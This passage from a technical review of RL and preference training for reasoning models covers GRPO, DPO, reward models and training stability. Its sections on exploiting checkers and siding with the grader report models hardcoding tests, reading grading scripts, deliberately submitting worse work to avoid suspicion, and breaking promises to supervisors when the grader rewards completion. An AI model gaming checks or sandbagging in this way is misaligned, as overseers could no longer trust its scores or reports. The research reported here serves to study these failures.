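The derivation makes the update legitimate for old samples, but it doesn't guarantee where repeated updates will lead. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* gives a counterexample with three possible responses:

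| Response | Reward | Share of stored samples | Reward minus stored average | Push on the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 30% | −0.58 | −0.174 |
| *b* | 0.8 | 60% | +0.22 | +0.132 |
| *c* | 1 | 10% | +0.42 | +0.042 |

The push is the share multiplied by the advantage. Response *b* gets the largest push because it is common in the data, and since the data never change, the policy settles on *b* although *c* is better. Fresh samples would correct this. Once the policy no longer produces *a* but still produces *b* and *c* in the same 6-to-1 ratio, the average reward is 0.83, so *b* is below average and training starts to favour *c*.

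This failure can occur only with graded rewards. If a checker gives only 1 or 0, every right response scores above the average of a dataset that contains both right and wrong responses, and every wrong one scores below it, so no wrong response can be in the position of *b*. Stale samples can still do harm in other ways, for instance by lowering the probability of old wrong responses long after the policy has stopped producing them.

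The paper's experiments separate the effect of the ratio from that of the clip. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K, in one setting with responses 8 to 23 updates old. Removing the ratio from GRPO made almost no difference, but removing the clip as well led to collapse. The clip therefore seems to work by limiting how far the policy moves, not by supporting a correction for stale data. Widening the clip so that a token's probability could fall to 40% of its old value or triple made learning faster without making it less stable. A higher learning rate with the usual clip did not produce the same gain. Results were similar for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learning to call software tools.

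The exception was training only on responses from the initial model, where the wide clip sped up learning but was no longer stable, and the narrow clip was stable but slow. So GRPO tolerates semi-online training but has trouble with fully offline training, much as DPO did in Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs. R1-Zero already relied on this tolerance at large scale, since its 16 updates per batch amount to semi-online training with $s = 16$. The claim that GRPO must stay on-policy is therefore too strict as a rule for training, although a proof for off-policy training is still missing.

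### Longer traces

None of these experiments settles how much fresh samples matter for long reasoning traces. Lanchantin and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens, Verma and Ravindran capped them at 896 or fewer, and Swamy and colleagues studied summaries. Xiong and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, but all their preference methods resampled every round, so they had no offline run for comparison.

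Old samples probably go stale faster when traces are long. Suppose a few dozen updates change the policy by a KL divergence of just 0.001 per token. A typical old trace of 2,000 tokens is then about 7 times less probable under the new policy than under the one that generated it, and a trace of 20,000 tokens is nearly 500 million times less probable. Neither DPO nor GRPO multiplies its updates by this factor, so it doesn't predict a loss of accuracy. But at the same value of $s$, a long trace is much further than a short one from what the model would generate now.

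However, developers of reasoning models have more to gain from stale samples than anyone training on GSM8K, because long traces are slow to generate and waiting for the slowest response before every update leaves hardware idle. This evidence doesn't show whether $s = 100$ would still match $s = 1$ on long traces. Testing that would mean repeating Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison with the same model and losses but a limit of 20,000 tokens or more.

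## Checked answers and preference judgements as training signals

Fresh samples make training better at raising the reward, so the result depends heavily on what the reward measures. Checkers and preference judgements both measure good reasoning imperfectly. A checker tests whether a response meets a fixed criterion, such as ending in 8, while a preference judgement records which of two responses a person, or a model standing in for one, rates higher.

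### Three hard cases

A right answer can come from faulty reasoning. In the bakery problem, a model that correctly finds 16 rolls left might forget the bags and divide 16 by the price of 2 dollars, which also gives 8. The checker gives this trace a full reward, and both GRPO and DPO then reinforce the wrong division. This division gives the right answer only when the bag size is the square of the price, so it would fail on most similar problems and be penalised there. Multiple-choice questions, such as those in ARC-Challenge, offer less protection against this kind of error.

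Judges of reasoning models usually see only the final answer, so their preference judgements, like answer checks, miss mistakes in the reasoning behind a correct answer. A person who read both traces would prefer the one with sound reasoning.

A proof has no short answer to match. If the task is to show that the sum of two odd numbers is even, the question already contains the conclusion, so only the argument can be graded. Trainers can have the model write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can verify every step. This check is stricter than answer matching, but somebody first has to state the theorem correctly in Lean, and the model has to be able to write in it. For a proof in ordinary prose, the trainer needs a human or AI judge, who may prefer a fluent proof with a gap to a clumsy but complete one.

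Then there is advice on which reasonable people differ, such as whether to leave a secure job to open a bakery. A checker has nothing to compare the reply with. Preference data at least record what people think, but training can exaggerate a majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer a cautious reply to an encouraging one. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) = \log 1.5$. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective then multiplies the odds of the cautious reply by

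$$e^{(\log 1.5)/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives the two replies equally often, a model trained with $\beta = 1$ gives the cautious one 60% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become about 58 to 1 in its favour, and the encouraging reply almost disappears. RL on a perfectly fitted reward model and DPO both have this optimum, so switching between them doesn't prevent this.

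### Exploiting a checker

The usual argument for checkers is that a policy can't raise its score by writing persuasively, which is mostly true of answer matching. If the reference answer is right, only responses that end in the correct answer earn the reward. Checkers more often fail by rejecting good work. In Verma and Ravindran's runs, the checker marked sound solutions wrong because they had hit the token limit. A checker can also miss a correct answer in an unexpected format, so part of a model's improvement under a checker may be better formatting.

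A model's improvement may not even depend on which answers the checker marks correct. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies why language models can improve when the rewards are random. In one experiment, two checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned different things from identical responses with identical random rewards. A higher score after training with a checker is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the checker's marks, unless a control run with random rewards does worse.

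Unit tests are easier to exploit. If the task is to write a function that computes the bakery's income, and the only test uses the numbers in the original problem, a function that always returns 8 passes. Adding tests makes this harder only if the model can't see them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hardcoding test cases and training on the test set among the things current AI systems routinely do to score well.

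Agents that can open files and run programs can go after the tests themselves. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, collected several cases:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recorded its highest cheating rate for any public model on that set-up.
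- Checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 searched for the grading script and read it. One model added an irrelevant piece of string-handling code because the script looked for it.
- A Claude Mythos model from Anthropic gained unauthorised access to the correct labels, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

Some of these cases come from evaluations, so they don't show directly that training rewarded the behaviour. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tests this more directly, using four training environments with planted flaws, including a misleading metric, a reward the model could tamper with, and a task in which the model evaluated itself. Models trained with RL in these environments often learned to exploit the flaws, although nobody had told them to.

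A checker that only compares two numbers is almost impossible to game, but an agent that shares a computer with its tests can game them. DPO doesn't prevent this, because a hardcoded program that passes the tests becomes the chosen response. A fixed dataset at least stops the policy from discovering new exploits and being rewarded for them during training, but trainers lose this protection when they switch to fresh samples.

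### Reward models, rubrics and AI judges

Where no program can decide, trainers most often use a learned reward model. They fit its scores $r_\phi$ to human comparisons by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

A reward model trained on preference pairs uses DPO's loss with an explicit score in place of the policy's log-ratio. The practical difference is that the reward model can score new responses, so it can supply rewards for GRPO or label new pairs for DPO.

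The choice of reward model can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used GRPO to train the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B with each of three reward models. The model's average score on three chat tests rose from 11.5 to 14.8 with the weakest reward model, 35.4 with their usual one and 39.0 with the strongest. They conclude that a strong reward model can preserve abilities outside chat, but their figures are mixed. With the strongest reward model, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 61.1% to 47.7%.

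Reward models can also miss errors that a simple program would catch. The IFEval benchmark tests explicit instructions such as "do not use commas". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72.3% on it after fine-tuning and 57.1% after GRPO on a reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the lower score to the reward model, which can't reliably detect whether a response followed such an instruction. A few lines of code can count commas, so a request for advice that includes a formatting rule needs both a programmatic check and a preference judgement.

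A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria. For the advice on opening a bakery, the criteria might be that the reply mentions savings, asks about dependants and admits uncertainty. A judge model marks each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. This makes the score easier to inspect, but somebody still has to choose the criteria, and a policy can satisfy each one with a single sentence without giving useful advice.

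Bhaskar and colleagues compared their models with released ones that had learned from other rewards. On four tests of chat and creative writing, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on checklist scores averaged 32.1, against 48.3 for theirs. BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, had trained two more of the released models:

| Starting model | Other reward | Score with other reward | Score with reward model |
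|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Checklist | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only | BLEU | 19.7 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | BLEU | 11.6 | 24.0 |

The gaps are large, but the models also differed in their training prompts and in whether they reasoned before answering. The tests also use AI judges, whose preferences may resemble those of a reward model. So the table shows that a good reward model works well, but provides much less evidence about whether rubrics are a bad idea.

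An AI judge needs no training on preferences, but it must be accurate enough that the policy can't earn higher ratings without giving better answers. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows what can happen otherwise. Qwen3.5-2B rated its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and trained on those ratings with GRPO. Even before training, 42 of the 71 clear ratings it gave in one test were 9s. The 60 runs produced models with different personalities, including a Communist Party loyalist and one that said its own draft deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a small model grading itself without criteria is an especially weak judge.

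### Reasoning before open-ended answers

Models trained on checked maths don't automatically become better at advice or essays. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems alone, and its score on AlpacaEval, a chat test, went from 29.7 to 28.5. They therefore tried to teach reasoning on open-ended requests directly, with a method they call RL with model-rewarded thinking. The policy writes a reasoning trace $z$ and then a response $y$, and a reward model scores only the response:

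$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

First they fine-tuned each model on about 6,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had prompted to write out a plan before answering. Then they trained it on about 7,500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using DPO, PPO or GRPO. For every model that reasoned first, they trained a counterpart that answered at once. The scores below average three chat tests, one of which runs from −100 to 100:

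| Starting model | Reasons first | Fine-tuned only | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 19.4 | 30.1 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| | No | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 21.1 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 39.2 |
| | No | 17.1 | 21.3 | 28.6 | 31.8 |

Reasoning first improved results by 4 to 8 points with all three methods. For Qwen, the fine-tuned model already led by 4 points before this training, so only part of the difference came from learning to reason better. In a blind human comparison on 50 prompts, a GRPO-trained model that reasoned first beat its counterpart 62% of the time, which is encouraging but uncertain with so few prompts.

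GRPO beat DPO by about 10 to 14 points, but this may not be evidence for RL, because the age of the DPO samples could explain the whole gap. Bhaskar and colleagues sampled all the DPO pairs from the initial model and kept them fixed, while PPO and GRPO used fresh responses. They call their DPO "on-policy" because the pairs came from the model being trained, though only from its starting weights. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, refreshing the samples improved DPO by at least 12 points on every test.

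The results without prior fine-tuning fit this explanation, at least for DPO. Starting from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, which could barely hold a conversation, DPO raised the average only from −28.7 to −21.1, while GRPO raised it to 15.6. Most fixed pairs from such a model contain two bad answers. PPO did not consistently beat DPO, though. On pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, PPO reached −19.4, compared with 3.7 for DPO and 29.0 for GRPO.

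The reasoning in these experiments was also short. One of the GRPO-trained Llama models wrote about 260 tokens of reasoning per prompt, compared with R1's 23,000 on AIME 2025. Cutting the reasoning below 128 tokens lowered the model's chat average from 35.4 to 27.2, and extending it above 512 raised the average to 37.5. A short plan seems to bring most of the benefit for a chat reply. Reasoning first didn't bring a general improvement in maths. After GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 45.2% on MATH-500 when it reasoned first and 50.6% when it didn't.

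Combining the two reward sources worked reasonably well. When training alternated between batches of chat and maths prompts, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.0% on MATH-500, close to the 24.7% from training on maths alone. However, its AlpacaEval score was 39.0, compared with 52.3 from training on chat alone. Each run had 120 updates, so the mixed run spent only 60 on each kind of prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues' mixed training also kept most of the maths gain.

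When Bhaskar and colleagues let the reward model read the reasoning trace as well as the final reply, the average over all seven of their main tests fell from 42.1 to 36.4. They suspect that a reward model trained on finished replies is poorly calibrated for reasoning traces. A preference signal that penalises bad reasoning would probably need preferences about reasoning, or step-level scores.

They also planted a flaw in the reward to see how quickly a policy would find it. Any response containing the word "absolutely" earned a bonus of half a standard deviation. The model that reasoned first exploited it much sooner:

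| Training step | Uses the word, no reasoning | Uses the word, reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Both models ended up exploiting the planted flaw to a similar extent, so reasoning mainly affected how quickly they did so. When trained with an ordinary reward model that had no planted flaw, the two models learned different habits. The one that answered at once added more bullet points, while the one that reasoned first added more self-praise and more closing questions designed to keep the user talking.

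### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Preference data can teach unwanted habits that none of its examples show. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced sycophantic agreement through the training of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the version for ordinary chat rather than the one that writes long reasoning traces. The model is trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and its developers publish a checkpoint from each stage.

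The study used 1,000 factual questions that all its models answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or a demand to admit the mistake. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer. It was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and RLVR left it roughly unchanged.

The DPO data contained no obvious source of this behaviour. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and 11 of about 260,000 involved a user correcting a fact. An AI judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones endorsed the user's position. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time.

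Blank and colleagues traced most of the rise to how OLMo's developers had made the pairs. For 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The developers assumed that the larger model's responses would be better, so nobody compared the two responses in each pair. The larger model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one.

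A little algebra shows why that matters. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models give to a response. Given two responses, one from each model, the probability that the chosen model wrote $y_1$ is

$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of $\log (p_C/p_R)$. DPO therefore learns to favour whatever the large model is more likely to write than the small one, regardless of quality. This includes better reasoning but also giving in to users.

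Several experiments support this account. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, but swapping the labels, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, produced a rate of 0.6%. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce sycophancy, which suggests the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

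Six other contrastive losses, including KTO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO, raised the rate of the habit at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised it less than half as much as DPO, because imitating the large model doesn't exaggerate its differences from the small one.

Preference optimisation alone doesn't explain the rise in sycophancy either. Tülu-3-8B, an earlier model, became slightly less sycophantic after DPO on pairs drawn from many models and judged by GPT. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt those pairs with the large and small Qwen models, the rate of sycophancy more than doubled. All the student models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were tested on one kind of quiz, so the size of the effect in larger reasoning models is unknown. Pairs like Pang and colleagues', in which one model writes both the right and the wrong solutions, avoid the difference between teachers,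 but training on them could still reinforce a habit that happens to be more common in right solutions.

### Habits that spread under a checked reward

The same thing can happen in RL. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ measure how strongly a response shows some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one update changes that response's probability. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by

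$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A trait spreads if the responses that show it tend to be the ones the update makes more probable, even if the trait didn't cause those responses to succeed.

Suppose a model follows the user's suggestion in 40% of its responses. Half of those responses are right, compared with 30% of the rest. An update that makes every right response 10% more probable, and wrong ones correspondingly less probable, raises the share that follow the suggestion from 40% to about 40.8%. Further updates can compound the increase, even though the reward depends only on correctness.

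Soubki and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the model was rewarded only for correct answers, which were checked without error. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model became sycophantic and followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

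So training on a checked reward doesn't guarantee less sycophancy than training on preference pairs, because the outcome depends on which traits accompany the rewarded responses. The Price equation follows from the definition of an average and applies to any training step, including one of DPO's. Blank and colleagues' result and this one differ mainly in why agreement went along with success. The stronger teacher was more agreeable in one case, and the user's suggestions were often right in the other.

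Some such traits are harmless. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a thinking mode, and *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines why RL moves the model towards the thinking style even though the reward depends only on the final answer. Among correct responses, those with larger advantages resembled the thinking style more. In a one-step test, reinforcing right answers and penalising wrong ones each moved the model towards that style. This shift is probably welcome for multi-step reasoning, but it arises in the same way as the sycophancy.

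### Siding with the grader

A tendency to work out what the grader rewards could accompany success on almost any task. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model aimed at pleasing the grader and one aimed at helping the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful work.

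Their test changes the model's beliefs by fine-tuning one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The styles are neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies then write code differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

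They applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader rose between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the grader conflicted with the user, the developer or an invented EU law. The model's choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

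A further test set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to succeed. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward task completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty was rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. An ordinary honesty test could therefore make the late checkpoint look reliably honest when its honesty depended on expecting a reward. The same method detected models that other researchers had trained to exploit their rewards. On one coding test, such training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

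This is good evidence that a large RL run can make a model more sensitive to its grader. It isn't evidence that DPO would have avoided the problem, since no checkpoint had an equivalent trained on preference pairs. The result also can't be compared with Blank and colleagues' 32%, because they measured a different habit in a much smaller model, after training on pairs that nobody had judged individually. A fair comparison of side effects would keep the starting model, tasks and reward the same and change only the update rule.

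*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) offers a more general account of why such traits spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

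Intuitively, varied training environments favour reward-seeking over tricks that work in only one environment. In 10,000 updates on a single environment, a trick specific to it can be reinforced every time. If those updates are spread over 100 environments, each local trick gets about 100 updates, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced by all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. This is a problem for developers because they normally add varied tasks to prevent narrow tricks. The reasoning is not specific to policy gradients, so DPO on varied checked tasks might favour the same habit.

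### Training for safety

Trainers can also reward good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models with RL on realistic situations in health, science, education and other fields. The situations target traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. The traits were meant to carry over to situations outside the training data, and on several alignment benchmarks they did.

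OpenAI did not publish its environments or data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* and trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, with 100 steps of GRPO. The model improved in fields it hadn't trained on and on separate alignment tests, and it held up better when prompted to adopt a harmful persona. Two newer models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect their synthetic data were too weak for those models, which also had less room to improve.

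Preference losses can serve related aims, such as the factual accuracy that *MR-Align* trains for. Its models, data and tests are different, so it can't show whether RL or preference pairs make a reasoning model safer. The o3 result is also a problem for either kind of training. A model may learn from honesty scenarios that graders reward honesty, and then behave well only while it believes that. Repeating the promise test after safety training, with the model's beliefs about the grader changed in both directions, would help distinguish this from honesty that doesn't depend on being graded.

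## Stability in training

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, chose preference learning for their maths models partly because RL methods such as PPO are often unstable. This common view is partly right. DPO has no critic whose errors can misdirect training, and on fixed data there can be no mismatch between the sampling and training programs. But DPO's loss can keep falling while the right answer becomes less likely, and when DPO trains on fresh samples, the model's outputs become less random, much as they do with GRPO. In the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO runs sometimes diverged without warning.

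### How the right answer can lose probability

In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen bakery trace and −3 for the rejected one gave a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. Suppose more training takes the log-ratios to −4 and −14. The margin rises to $0.1 \times (-4 - (-14)) = 1.0$ and the loss falls to 0.31, even though the probability of the correct trace has dropped from 7.4 times its value under the reference model to about 1/55 of that value. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, and the DPO loss does not control which ones.

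Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, such as another correct route to 8 dollars, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

Displacement is easy to cause because the margin depends on probability ratios. Cutting the rejected response's probability from two in a million to one in a million adds as much to the margin as doubling the chosen response's probability. Xiong, Shi and colleagues describe how the rejected response's gradient dominates once that response is much less likely than the chosen one, so that training turns into unlearning it.

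Razin and colleagues produced displacement with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely. Their explanation starts from the vector $W_z$ that the model's last layer holds for each token $z$. In a simplified model of training, the log-probability of any other token changes at a rate proportional to

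$$\langle W_z,\; W_c - W_r\rangle$$

plus an amount that is the same for all tokens, where $c$ is the chosen token and $r$ the rejected one. "No" and "Never" have much in common, and the subtraction removes it. What remains need not point towards "No" at all, and here it favoured "Yes".

In longer responses, the network's internal state at each position matters too. Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of these hidden vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues score each pair by

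$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. The first term measures how far pushing the rejected response down also pushes the chosen one down, and the second how far the chosen response's own update lifts it. Two long solutions that differ in one line have nearly the same hidden vectors at thousands of positions, so the two pushes almost cancel and the right solution gets little net support.

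If the rejected solution is also longer, the downward push can outweigh the upward one. Suppose every token had the same hidden vector, of length 1. A 100-token chosen response and a 200-token rejected one would score $100 \times 200 - 100^2 = 10{,}000$, while swapping the lengths would give −20,000. Real hidden vectors are less uniform, but they tend to point in similar directions, and in high-scoring pairs the rejected response was often the longer one. This matters for reasoning because shorter responses were at first more likely to be right in Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs.

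According to an older account, displacement is caused by pairs whose responses differ by only a few edits. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes Smaug, a method that adds a penalty to keep the chosen response likely in such cases. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement, but their own score correctly ranked groups of 512 pairs. However, they tested this on general chat data, which probably contains few pairs as similar as two maths solutions that differ by one line.

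The clearest harm came in safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely without giving the model an unsafe response to avoid. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall.

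Pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution at least differ in correctness, which is what matters. Jiao and colleagues trained on pairs of correct solutions ranked by the quality of their steps, which look riskier, and accuracy still rose. Displacement is therefore worth measuring in a maths run, but it does not by itself mean that the run has failed.

### The dispute over a likelihood term

One possible remedy is to add a loss term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen response. Pang and colleagues called this term crucial, Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from it, and Xiong, Shi and colleagues found it harmful.

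Xiong, Shi and colleagues trained Gemma-1.1-7B to solve maths problems by writing reasoning and Python code, in solutions of at most 2,048 tokens. They ran up to three rounds of DPO on fresh right–wrong pairs, leaving the Python interpreter's output out of the loss. Their GSM8K results look contradictory beside Pang and colleagues' until the starting models are included:

| Study | Starting model | DPO | DPO with likelihood term |
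|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-2-70B-Chat | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| Pang and colleagues | The same, fine-tuned on right solutions | 60.3% | 73.1% |
| Xiong, Shi and colleagues | Gemma after 100 steps of fine-tuning | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| Xiong, Shi and colleagues | Gemma after three full passes of fine-tuning | 83.9% | 81.7% |

The first three rows show one round of preference training, and the last shows the full procedure. Gemma's MATH accuracy followed the same pattern. Adding the term raised it from 27.9% to 30.1% in the lightly tuned model but lowered it from 51.2% to 49.5% in the well-tuned one. Xiong, Shi and colleagues conclude that the term helps when the starting model is badly underfitted.

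That resolves most of the dispute but fits the second row poorly, because Pang and colleagues had already fine-tuned that model on correct solutions and the term still added 12.8 points. Perhaps the model was still underfitted, since its fine-tuning data covered only about 7,500 problems, while Gemma's had 510,000 examples.

The size and number of updates may also matter. Pang and colleagues used a learning rate of $7\times10^{-7}$ for up to 5,000 steps. Xiong, Shi and colleagues used $4\times10^{-7}$ for Gemma and usually got their best model within 600 steps. At $10^{-6}$, their models' reasoning collapsed after a few steps. They recommend fresh samples and a small learning rate to stop the chosen response from losing probability. Lanchantin and colleagues used fresh samples and saw little such loss, so the term had little to correct.

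Making the chosen solutions more likely does not always make the model more accurate. Partway through the third round, the chosen solutions had an average log-probability of −126 with the term and −166 without it, yet the final model was more accurate without it. Xiong, Shi and colleagues think the term made the model's outputs too narrow, which left later rounds with less to learn from. The term is worth trying if the chosen responses are becoming less likely and accuracy is also falling.

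### Repeated passes and a clip for DPO

Fixed preference pairs are easy to reuse, but because the correct answer is always preferred to the incorrect one, each extra training pass can move the policy further from the reference model.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, borrow PPO's clip to limit this. Write $h = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for each response's implicit reward and $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ for its change since a recent snapshot of the policy. Their method, P²O, replaces DPO's margin $h_c - h_r$ with the smaller of

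$$\rho_c h_c - \rho_r h_r \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{clip}(\rho_c)\,h_c - \mathrm{clip}(\rho_r)\,h_r$$

and adds a KL penalty. The clip keeps each $\rho$ between 0.85 and 1.15. A second version, PKTO, does the same with KTO's loss.

On a dialogue dataset with the smallest GPT-2 model, the average KL divergence per token from the reference model was 1.13 after DPO, 0.87 after P²O and 0.41 after PKTO. Removing the clip from P²O raised the divergence to about 61. Three updates per batch worked better than one, but five made training diverge even with the clip.

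These experiments are too small for their results to generalise to reasoning models. The largest model had 1 billion parameters, and each run used 400 training pairs cut off at 256 tokens. Accuracy was the share of 100 held-out pairs that a model ranked correctly, which doesn't measure whether it can solve problems. On Orca, the reasoning-focused dataset, the two larger models ranked 63% and 73% of pairs correctly when trained with P²O, compared with 77% and 80% with ordinary DPO. PKTO did slightly better than DPO on one of those models and tied with it on the other.

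Long traces would also be a problem for P²O, because $\rho$ covers the whole response. If every token's probability rose equally, a 100-token solution would reach the upper limit after a rise of 0.14% per token, and a 10,000-token trace would reach it after a rise of 0.0014%. P²O would need a looser limit or a clip on individual tokens to be usable at that length.

### Entropy collapse

RL's best-known failure is a loss of randomness. If the policy almost always writes the same solution, GRPO's groups become unanimous and give it nothing to learn from. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, use an approximation that shows when this happens. If an update changes the score $z(v)$ that the model gives each possible next token $v$ before converting scores to probabilities, entropy at that point changes by about

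$$\Delta h \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\, \Delta z(v)\big)$$

Suppose the bakery model writes 36 with probability 0.8 and 32 with probability 0.2, for an entropy of 0.50. Raising the score of 36 by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.02, and raising the score of 32 by 0.1 increases it by about as much. Rewarding an answer the model already prefers therefore makes it more certain. A model that is usually right gets most of its rewards for such answers, so it loses some entropy as it succeeds. The approximation predicted the direction of change in 95.5% of the intervals between checkpoints, excluding the runs that failed.

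The amount of entropy is a poor guide to accuracy, though. Yu, Li and Wu trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with six RL methods. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early on and still reached 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH-500. In every final model, failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones, so average entropy can fall simply because fewer responses fail. A more useful test is whether the model still finds different correct solutions.

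Several remedies for falling entropy act on the tokens or updates that cause it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes Clip-Cov, which blocks the gradient on a few tokens with high covariance between log-probability and advantage, and KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty to such tokens. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, for random rewards, that the lower limit of PPO's ordinary clip raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. It also reports that tuning these limits prevents entropy collapse on maths tasks. These findings support DAPO's choice to loosen the upper limit.

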